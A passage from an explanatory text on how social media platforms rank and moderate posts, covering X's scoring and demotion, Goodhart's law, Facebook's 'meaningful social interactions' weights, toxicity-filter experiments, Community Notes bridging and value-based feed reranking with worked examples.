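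X adjusts the score further after computing the sum. If the predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, X moves the score into a narrow range just above zero, below every other post's score. This prevents later penalties from raising a negative score. For example, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which would otherwise raise a score of −0.20 to −0.15. Mick also found a 70% penalty, which X had switched off, for posts from these accounts with unusually many reposts per like or an unusual number of link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity".

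### Demotion near the policy line

Platforms can also demote a post based on a classifier's output or a reviewer's judgment, regardless of how the viewer is expected to react. On X, a visibility system separate from the ranking score can allow a post, put a warning in front of it or drop it from the feed. This system applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so a post with a spam label or certain sexual content can still reach the author's followers after X stops recommending it to anyone else.

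One of these labels comes from a "high recall" spam classifier, which catches more spam but also flags more harmless posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests that X can tolerate such mistakes in recommendations more easily than in posts from accounts that users have chosen to follow.

The same reasoning explains why demotion is attractive for disputed posts. Ana and Ben, who disagree about how bad a wrongful removal is, remove posts above probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Suppose they can now also demote a post. They both think that wrongly demoting a post is a tenth as bad as wrongly removing it, and that demotion prevents 60% of the harm from a violation. The expected cost of demotion is

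(1 − *p*) × 0.1 × c_wrong + *p* × 0.4 × c_miss

Choosing the cheapest of the three actions gives these ranges:

| | Leave alone | Demote | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.69 | above 0.69 |
| Ben | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |

Ana and Ben still disagree about many posts, but Ana would no longer remove any post that Ben would leave alone. Raters in the study by Atreja and colleagues also favoured reducing a post's distribution far more often than removing it.

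This calculation covers posts that might violate a rule. When a platform demotes posts that it accepts are within its rules, as Meta does, the people who wrote them can't dispute the demotion by arguing that they broke no rule.

The main objection to demotion is that its targets can't see it. A post may still appear on its author's profile and get likes from regular followers while new viewers stop arriving, so the author can't easily tell whether the platform demoted it or people found it dull. Narayanan wrote that platforms were increasingly demoting borderline content silently instead of removing it, and that this had created a major transparency problem. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that many conservatives suspected Twitter of restricting their reach before Elon Musk bought it, and that others have since accused X of restricting his opponents.

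This objection also affects the calculation. If Ben decides that a hidden demotion, which nobody can appeal, is half as bad as a removal, he will demote only posts between about 0.88 and 0.92.

X began testing a partial remedy in August 2026. Users in the test can download a summary of the labels from the past month that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts. According to Social Media Today, X said it wanted people to be able to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach". The test covers a random group of accounts that are at least a year old and, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, have posted at least ten times in the past month.

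Neither a list of labels nor a published multiplier would show how many viewers a post lost. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that their reach could have grown by more or less than that, because users' reactions affect later rankings. Posts can also rank low without any label because the model predicts that viewers will click "not interested". Platforms have a reason to keep some details private, since spammers can use them to avoid detection, but this better justifies hiding how a classifier works than hiding from authors that it has flagged their post.

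### What "not interested" and surveys can say about harm

In Twitter's older code, when a user clicked "not interested" on a post, all posts by the same author had their scores cut to a fifth for that user, and the penalty faded over 140 days, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The ranking model also used past negative feedback to predict whether other users would react the same way. Narayanan welcomed the large weight on these predictions because it lets people teach the system what they don't want.

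However, the click is ambiguous evidence of harm. One person may click on post B because it insults their religion, and another because they are tired of hearing about the flood. Mick advises people who want more reach to stay on topic, which treats the signal mostly as a measure of relevance.

A report is closer to a claim of harm, but people can also use reports to silence opponents. According to comments in X's code, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it. It counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in their home feed, so people who coordinate by sharing a link to a post and reporting it should have little effect on its score. Their reports could still lead to enforcement outside the ranking formula.

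Platforms can use surveys to ask users about harm directly. A platform might ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time or upset them, train a model to predict the answers for other posts, and add the prediction to the score with its own weight. X's August code includes a slot for an occasional survey at position 12 in the feed. Without a survey, the formula would count an hour spent arguing under post B as interest, even if the user wishes they had never seen the post. Survey answers can also distinguish boredom from distress. Some platforms instead look for approval from groups that usually disagree, which is known as bridging.

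Few people answer surveys, though, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Respondents can report only the harm they notice. Someone who believed the video about vaccines and infertility might say it was worth watching. And a survey in the feed can't reach members of the religious minority who have left the platform because of posts like B.

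## How a specified objective comes apart from the intended outcome

A platform can meet its objective without getting the outcome it wanted. In November 2023, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, began hiding posts and comments with high toxicity scores from some members' newsfeeds. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) compared 50,000 of these members with 50,000 who saw everything. The filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Instagram and TikTok have presented similar filters as a way to help people express themselves and have more respectful discussions. But over the next 60 days, the Nextdoor members with the filter didn't visit, post or comment any more than the others. They didn't write measurably fewer offensive comments either, though such comments were so rare that the trial could have missed quite a large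 change.

People often attribute gaps like this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the Nextdoor case, offensive posts and low participation may occur together without one causing the other. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists this as causal Goodhart, one of four versions of the law.

### Four ways a proxy fails

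A proxy can leave out something that matters. If a platform's only objective is to reduce views of hate speech, lowering the removal threshold never makes the measured result worse, however many permitted posts the platform deletes, because the measure doesn't count those deletions.

A proxy may also track the intended outcome only within its ordinary range. A holiday photograph with ten comments has probably pleased more people than one with none, but a post with thousands of comments may have started a fight. Hagey and Horwitz's *Wall Street Journal* report on internal company documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describes a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say that drew 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this failure at extreme values extremal Goodhart. El-Mhamdi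 and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a huge amount. If very large gaps are common enough, the posts with the highest scores will mostly be those where the proxy is most inaccurate, and optimizing it further can make the outcome worse.

People adapt to a proxy once it affects them. If a feed rewards comments, publishers learn to write posts that provoke them, and if a filter looks for certain words, some users avoid them.

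Finally, a review system learns only from the posts it selects for review. Suppose a classifier trained mostly on English gives low scores to abuse in Amharic. Reviewers rarely see that abuse, so they rarely label it, the scores stay low, and the platform's figures show little abuse in Amharic. Meta partly addressed this problem by giving higher priority in its review queue to kinds of posts that reviewers had seldom checked.

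An earlier Nextdoor trial, in 2022, similarly missed hostile comments that nobody reported. Its filter acted only on comments that a member had already reported, and its measure of success counted a comment as offensive only if somebody had reported it. The filter reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%, probably because people had read many of them before anyone complained.

### Why optimising harder can make things worse

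*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of objectives that omit things people care about. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on limited resources, so the system eventually has to reduce some to increase others. It keeps changing the world until it has maximized its objective.

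Their example is a feed whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). The true value of the feed is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents as

*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The numbers below are invented to fit this example, in which no attribute can fall below zero.

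| Optimisation | *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Objective (*A* + *B*) | True value | Value if *C* and *D* count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Hard | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, raising revenue and engagement quality by four points each while diversity and well-being lose two. From there to the third row, the losses exceed the gains, and in the last step diversity and well-being fall by one point each while revenue and engagement quality rise by only 0.07 points each. The objective rises throughout, so a platform that tracks only the objective sees steady improvement.

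The last column shows how someone who thinks diversity and well-being matter twice as much would judge the same feed. For that person, moving from no optimisation to moderate optimisation brought no net gain. People who can see all four attributes may therefore still disagree about when the platform should have stopped optimising.

In this example the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It also assumes, roughly, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each further increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective to its limit eventually pushes the true value below any given level, whichever attributes the designer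 left out and however the system optimises.

Real feeds may not meet these conditions, because diversity and well-being don't necessarily compete with revenue for a fixed budget, and engineers usually step in before a system reaches its limit. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies work in their model. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the designer can keep revising the objective so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that point. The second remedy requires someone to keep observing all the attributes between revisions, including those that were originally too hard to measure.

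### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a new way to rank its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, described the goal in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* as more "connecting with people" and less "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg said that the change should improve people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and it feared that people would eventually leave.

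The new objective was a points total called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, lists 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, 15 for a reply to an event invitation, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger response.

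Facebook chose the weights in little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also used past experiments to estimate which kinds of feedback led people to post more, so the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting. Respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about how, so Facebook multiplied the points by a number for closeness, which was 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. So a five-word insult from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes before any adjustment for closeness.

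The change worked by Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. In their reports on the documents, Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz, citing a 2019 note, writes that time in the News Feed rose. People found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many of the users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 said that their feeds had got worse.

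Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In 2019 they confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Publishers and politicians had adapted. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm change. These complaints are weaker evidence than Facebook's data on reshares and reactions, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own choices.

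Some commentators thought press reports made too much of the angry emoji. The Cato Institute pointed out that every emoji reaction had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called the result an unintended consequence. Reason magazine added that a video of police abuse can also rightly make people angry. These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook set out to provoke anger and to avoid treating anger itself as harm, but they don't change the finding that posts drawing angry reactions were, on the whole, worse.

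Facebook reduced the weight of an angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public. After the weight went to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Demoting bad posts had been less reliable, because a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even when Facebook halved their scores.

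Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it significantly reduced MSI. The narrower change relied on a classifier to recognise civic posts. Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* says that the classifier missed many of these posts in countries at risk of violence, so staff planned to test removing the term for all content there.

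Facebook's researchers found that a ranking change favoured angry and misleading posts and that publishers and parties were responding to it. The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the change was "the source of the world's divisions" and said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be true, but the researchers' claim was narrower. The documents described in these reports don't measure how much the change divided society as a whole.

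### Impulses and considered preferences

Facebook had commercial reasons to want more engagement, but a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could be misled in the same way. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

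Their model gives each user a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self wants to see some number of posts, on average 1/(1 − *q*). Each of these is worth *v* and costs *W*, the value of what the user could have done instead. After that, the user would like to leave, but each post has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive self to look at one more. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, which are worth nothing to the considered self but still cost *W* each. If the user visits at all, then on average

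session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so that the user wants ten posts. The platform then tries two changes to its feed:

| Feed | Posts the user wanted | Extra posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (higher *q*) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
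| More tempting (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 posts to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other much worse off. The platform sees only the longer session. If it makes the feed more tempting, sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches 5/6, where the user's net benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user is better off staying away, so engagement suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

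In the model, posts that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case some temptation is worth having. To find out whether they are, a platform needs information beyond session length, such as survey responses. Self-control problems may be common. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, cite evidence that they affect up to 60% of social media users.

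The model treats the preferences a user has on reflection as their real ones. Like X's ranking score, it has no term for harm to anyone else.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the link between toxicity and engagement without the platforms' help. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began to hide toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3, meaning that a classifier expected at least three in ten people to call it toxic. (An article by one of the researchers in ProMarket gives the threshold as 0.2.)

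For six weeks, the extension hid 7% of what this group would have seen, and the average toxicity of the rest was 73% lower than in the control group. They spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Part of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit. The toxicity of the group's own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

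The extension would have made these people worse off if engagement measured welfare. To check whether it does, the researchers showed 4,120 other people posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts later, assuming they would charge more for unpleasant ones. There was some evidence that people wanted more money for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than its polite version. Hateful posts may therefore attract clicks while making readers worse off, and a single toxicity score doesn't distinguish them from posts that merely contain swearing.

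The fall in engagement contrasts with the Nextdoor trial, where hiding offensive posts changed almost nothing. Nextdoor had much less to hide, since offensive posts made up less than 0.1% of the posts its members viewed before the trial. Changing the whole ranking has larger effects. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of a video platform in India and found that replacing the ranked feed with random posts cut exposure to toxic content by 27% and use of the platform by 35%. People with the random feed also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts.

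A later experiment that measured mental health directly, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), hid toxic content on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 desktop users. Hiding toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen non-toxic content had no such effect. Hiding toxic content also made people lonelier, and the effect was larger for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers think the filter removed some of what people's friends and political allies were arguing about.

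This is one fairly small study and needs repeating. It also measured only the people who would have read the posts, not the people the posts attacked. The researchers cite other work linking online hatred to violence against minorities. A platform that wants to protect its readers' mental health and one that wants to prevent attacks on minorities might draw opposite conclusions about the same filter.

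### How users adapt to a filter

In these experiments, the people who wrote the toxic posts didn't know their posts were hidden. When users know what a filter allows, they can change what they post. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game in which the platform first chooses a filter and users then respond.

In a simplified version, each post has a harmfulness score. A user's honest opinion would score *x*, but a harmful trend is popular, and moving towards it brings attention. The user posts a version that scores *z*. If the filter allows it, the user's payoff is

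*ez* − *c*(*z* − *x*)²

where *e* is the reward for following the trend and *c* is the cost of misrepresenting one's views. A blocked post brings no attention. Without a filter, the best choice is *z* = *x* + *e*/(2*c*). Suppose *e* is 1 and *c* is 0.25, so that everyone exaggerates by two points, and the platform then blocks scores above 6.

| Honest score | Posted without a filter | Posted with the filter |
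|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 6 |

The filter doesn't affect the mildest user. The middle user exaggerates less, and the most extreme user tones the post down to avoid losing the audience, so two of the three now post exactly at the line. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that a platform can discourage exaggeration most by drawing the line where many posts are close to it. But that also blocks many people from posting the version they wanted, which the paper counts as a loss of free speech. Finding the best compromise is NP-hard even for simple filters, which means nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. The paper offers an approximate method and tests it on artificial data.

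In the model, a lower score means a less harmful post. In practice, some users find wording that lowers the score but conveys the same meaning to their readers, so the platform's figures improve without any reduction in harm. The paper mentions such disguises, but its equation can't distinguish them from posts that were sincerely toned down.

Ranking can also reward people for posting content that the rules only just allow. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that engagement rises as posts approach the limit of what a platform allows, wherever that limit is, even when people say afterwards that they disliked what they saw. If the feed ranks posts by engagement, a stricter rule may just move the most rewarded posts to the new limit. Demoting posts near the limit reduces the reward, but people can learn to anticipate the demotion too.

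### When the objective serves a goal that others reject

Facebook's angry-reaction weight was a mistake by almost anyone's standards, including Facebook's own. Setting the weight to zero reduced misinformation without making users less active. The remedy for this kind of misspecified objective is largely technical. The platform can measure the outcome it neglected, add it to the objective, send a wider range of posts to reviewers, and revise the weights when people adapt to them.

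Downstream MSI was different because the company had evidence that the term spread false content, and Zuckerberg still didn't want to remove it more widely if that reduced engagement much. To that extent the objective matched what he wanted, and his critics disagreed with the priority he gave engagement. Better measurement doesn't resolve such a conflict and might make it worse. A platform that values time spent above all can use precise data to find which hostile posts hold people's attention and show more of them.

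The remedy then has to change the platform's incentives or who makes the decision. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms its users if that content keeps them online longer. In their model, a platform funded by subscriptions lacks this incentive because people pay less for a service that harms them. This result may not hold if people join mainly because others have.

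Competition may not be enough to limit harmful content, because users who leave a dominant platform can push platforms to show more of it (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026, *Addictive Platform Design*). In the paper's model, making users more aware of the harm leads platforms to show less harmful content, but may also increase the dominant platform's market share. Both papers are theoretical and take it as settled which content is harmful.

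When people disagree about harm, critics may reject a platform goal that has nothing to do with money. People who object to the insults that Meta has allowed since January 2025 would still object if its classifiers applied the new policy perfectly. They have to persuade Meta to change the policy, seek a law that requires the change, or find a way for users to choose different rules. Such a choice doesn't become neutral because a platform presents it as a technical correction. Facebook said it was changing its ranking to encourage healthier interaction, but Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, saw the change as a cover for showing people fewer conservative videos.

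Outsiders can seldom tell a mistake from a deliberate priority, because they don't see which corrections a company considered and rejected. The public learned of Zuckerberg's reservations about downstream MSI only because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed the documents.

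## Ranking for agreement across groups, for social values and for users' own choices

When users disagree about harm, a platform can change how it ranks content without first deciding who is right. It can favour content that opposing groups both approve of, add a social value such as respect for political opponents to the ranking score, or let each user choose the weights. Researchers have tried all three approaches on real feeds, and each has drawn a serious objection.

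### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, adds context to posts on X that may mislead people. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is the best-known use of bridging. Meta has also used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

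A simple average of the ratings would let any large or well-organised group push through the notes it liked. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), who described the method for Twitter in *Birdwatch*, therefore split each rating into parts:

predicted rating = *μ* + *a* + *h* + *v* × *w*

Here *μ* is the average rating across all notes, *a* is how generous this rater tends to be, *h* is the note's general helpfulness, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's. The system works as follows:

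1. It turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful.
2. It searches for the values of all these terms that best predict the ratings. Nobody tells it anyone's politics. It puts people who rate notes alike close together on the viewpoint scale, which often ends up resembling left and right.
3. It penalises large values of *h* more heavily than large viewpoint terms. A note therefore gets credit for general helpfulness only if viewpoint can't explain its ratings.
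4. It shows the note if *h* reaches a threshold, which Twitter set at 0.40.

X has since added further models and checks to this basic method.

Suppose volunteers propose two notes for the post that blames a flood on a religious minority. One links to an engineers' report about a failed dam. The other explains that the post repeats an old slander against the minority. Four in five raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest have −1, all are equally generous, and *μ* is 0.2. Ignoring the penalties, the calculation gives:

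| | Dam report | Slander |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from viewpoint +1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average rating from viewpoint −1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Note's viewpoint, *w* | 0 | 0.45 |
| General helpfulness, *h* | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

The note about slander has the higher average mostly because one side has more raters. In the model, viewpoint accounts for much of the note's support (0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 on one side and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the other), which leaves too little for *h*.

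This strictness limits how many notes appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about American elections for which volunteers had proposed notes that the Center judged accurate. Of these posts, 209 (74%) had no note visible to all users. Waiting for ratings from both sides also takes time. Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, concluded that notes may arrive too late to reduce engagement early on, when posts spread fastest.

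### When agreement leaves out a minority

The note about slander might be as accurate as the one about the dam, and the minority might care about it more, but it fails because one side dislikes it. A system that requires agreement can therefore hide a minority's complaint whenever the complaint divides people.

A small group can also be outvoted without any such division. Suppose another note plays down an attack on one of the minority's temples. Members of the minority make up 4% of the raters on each side and all rate the note unhelpful, while everyone else gives it an average of 0.7. The overall average falls only to 0.67 and *h* to 0.47, so X would show the note. The model has a single viewpoint scale, and this group isn't at either end of it.

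One reply is that Community Notes only adds information. If a note fails, the post is no worse than before, and the platform can still remove the post for breaking a rule. This is a good reason to use bridging to add context, but it doesn't justify letting bridging decide whether a threat stays up. The two sides may also agree more often than the minority fears, as Democrats and Republicans do about which hate speech platforms should remove.

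A platform could also treat the minority as a separate group and score each note by its lowest approval from any group. The note about the temple would then score zero. But any group could also block a note that correctly criticised that group, and somebody would have to decide which groups count, a choice as open to dispute as the make-up of a jury of raters.

### Turning a political science measure into a ranking score

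Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, put a value directly into the ranking instead. They take a concept that social scientists already know how to measure, turn it into instructions for rating posts, and have a language model apply them. They call the result a societal objective function.

They chose anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists had measured in a study of 32,059 people. The measure has eight parts:

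- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have friends in the other party
- biased judgement of political facts

The original survey questions measure what a person thinks, so the researchers had to decide which features of a post would encourage each attitude in its readers. For dislike of the other party, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post got 1 point if it had neither, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. The eight ratings add up to a score from 8 to 24, and the feed shows the posts with the lowest scores first.

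In the first study, two researchers rated 405 political posts from public Facebook pages by hand, with high agreement (0.895, where 1 is perfect). In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans then either saw no feed or read 60 of these posts in one of six versions of a feed. Afterwards they rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares each group's animosity with that of people whose feed ranked posts by engagement.

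| Feed | Difference in animosity, in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 | Yes |
| High-scoring posts replaced with others | −4.5 | Yes |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.2 | No |
| Liberal and conservative posts balanced | −1.0 | No |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 | Yes |
| No feed | −8.1 | Yes |

The new ranking did no better than showing the newest posts first, a simpler method that requires neither a theory of democracy nor a language model. People who saw no posts had the lowest animosity. The most likely explanation is that ranking by engagement made people more hostile and the other rankings avoided some of that effect. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a chronological feed did as well, but expect platforms to want some control over what people see.

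None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. Moving posts down didn't significantly change how long people spent on the feed. In an analysis not planned in advance, the fall in animosity came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

Participants saw the warnings as a much greater threat to free speech than any other version of the feed. Moving or replacing posts raised no such concern, but participants could not see which posts had moved or disappeared. They might have objected if they had known, as people do when they discover that a platform has secretly demoted them.

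The second study tested whether GPT-4 could do the rating. The team gave it the coders' instructions, refined the wording on 205 posts and tested it on the other 200. Its total scores ranked the posts much as the human scores did (rank correlation of 0.75). But its agreement with the coders on support for undemocratic practices was slightly worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to how rare such posts were, since the coders had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating.

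In the third study, in June 2023, 558 new participants read a feed ranked by engagement, by the human scores or by GPT-4's scores. Average animosity was 74.8 points with the engagement ranking, 69.0 with the human scores and 69.3 with GPT-4's, so ranking by GPT-4's scores reduced animosity nearly as much as ranking by the human scores. Time spent again didn't differ.

These studies measured people's feelings within minutes of reading a feed of only political posts. The paper cites estimates that only about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts are political, so the same ranking would affect a much smaller share of posts in an ordinary feed.

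### A ten-day test on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on people's own feeds. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people on X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days without X's involvement. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity. The extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more.

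People who saw fewer of these posts came to feel warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more came to feel colder. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 2.1 points on the 100-point thermometer. That is less than half the effect in the earlier studies, but it came from real feeds that also contained plenty of other material. In large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, changes such as restoring chronological order had no measurable effect on polarisation. The experiment ran for ten days, which is too short to know whether the change would have lasted.

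### Who decides that the value is good

The score meant to reduce hostility between parties also penalises some posts that many people would defend. For example, a civil rights group might write an angry post saying that a state has closed polling stations in Black neighbourhoods. Under the instructions for "support for undemocratic practices", a post that doesn't support such practices still gets 2 points if it contains name-calling, emotion or exaggeration. The group's post would therefore get points for supporting practices it condemns, and would move down the feed.

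The same instructions give 3 points to a post that supports undemocratic practices and contains both name-calling and emotion. They define no rating for a post that calmly argues for closing polling stations. This gap may have contributed to GPT-4's poor agreement with the coders on this part of the measure. Better instructions could close the gap, but they wouldn't settle how much anger a healthy democracy needs.

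Jia and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They write that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and recommend balancing several values instead of pursuing one. Much like the jury learning researchers, they reply that existing feeds already favour some values, and that people can argue about a value more easily once it is explicit.

That reply does little to reassure someone who fears that a government or a platform's owner will choose the value, because the same method could demote criticism of either. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine who chooses.

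### Letting users set the weights

If people can't agree on a value, a platform can let them choose their own. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a user's feed on X by any combination of 78 values. They started with 145 values from six published lists, including psychologists' general theories and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped those that a model couldn't recognise in a single post, such as diversity of content, which left 111. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78.

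The user gives each value *k* a weight, *w*ₖ, between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). A language model rates how strongly the post expresses the value, *r*ₖ, as 0, 1 or 2. The score is

score = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

This is the same kind of weighted sum that platforms use, except that the user chooses the weights and the terms are values instead of predicted reactions. For example, a user might give "Wisdom" a weight of 1 and "Restraint" a weight of −0.5. If strong expression of a value counts as 2, a post that strongly expresses both scores 2 − 1 = 1 and ranks below a post that strongly expresses only wisdom, which scores 2.

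In a test on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a value was present. Kolluri and colleagues then had 257 people try the extension for about ten minutes. Of these, 44 could use all 78 values, and the others could use only one of the six lists.

Each value in the full library was used by at least about a third of the people who had access to it, but most were used by fewer than half. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 when people had a single list and 0.07 when they had the full library, perhaps because they found more precise alternatives such as "Tolerance". In separate interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library. These results show that people want different things from a feed, but ten minutes is too short to find out whether they would be happier with what they chose.

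*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller set of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values such as caring and tolerance close together and conflicting ones such as caring and dominance on opposite sides. The method scores posts as Alexandria does, but rates each value from 0 to 6.

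The researchers tested whether people could see the effect of their own settings. In the first experiment, 141 people each compared two unlabelled versions of their X feed, one in X's usual order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

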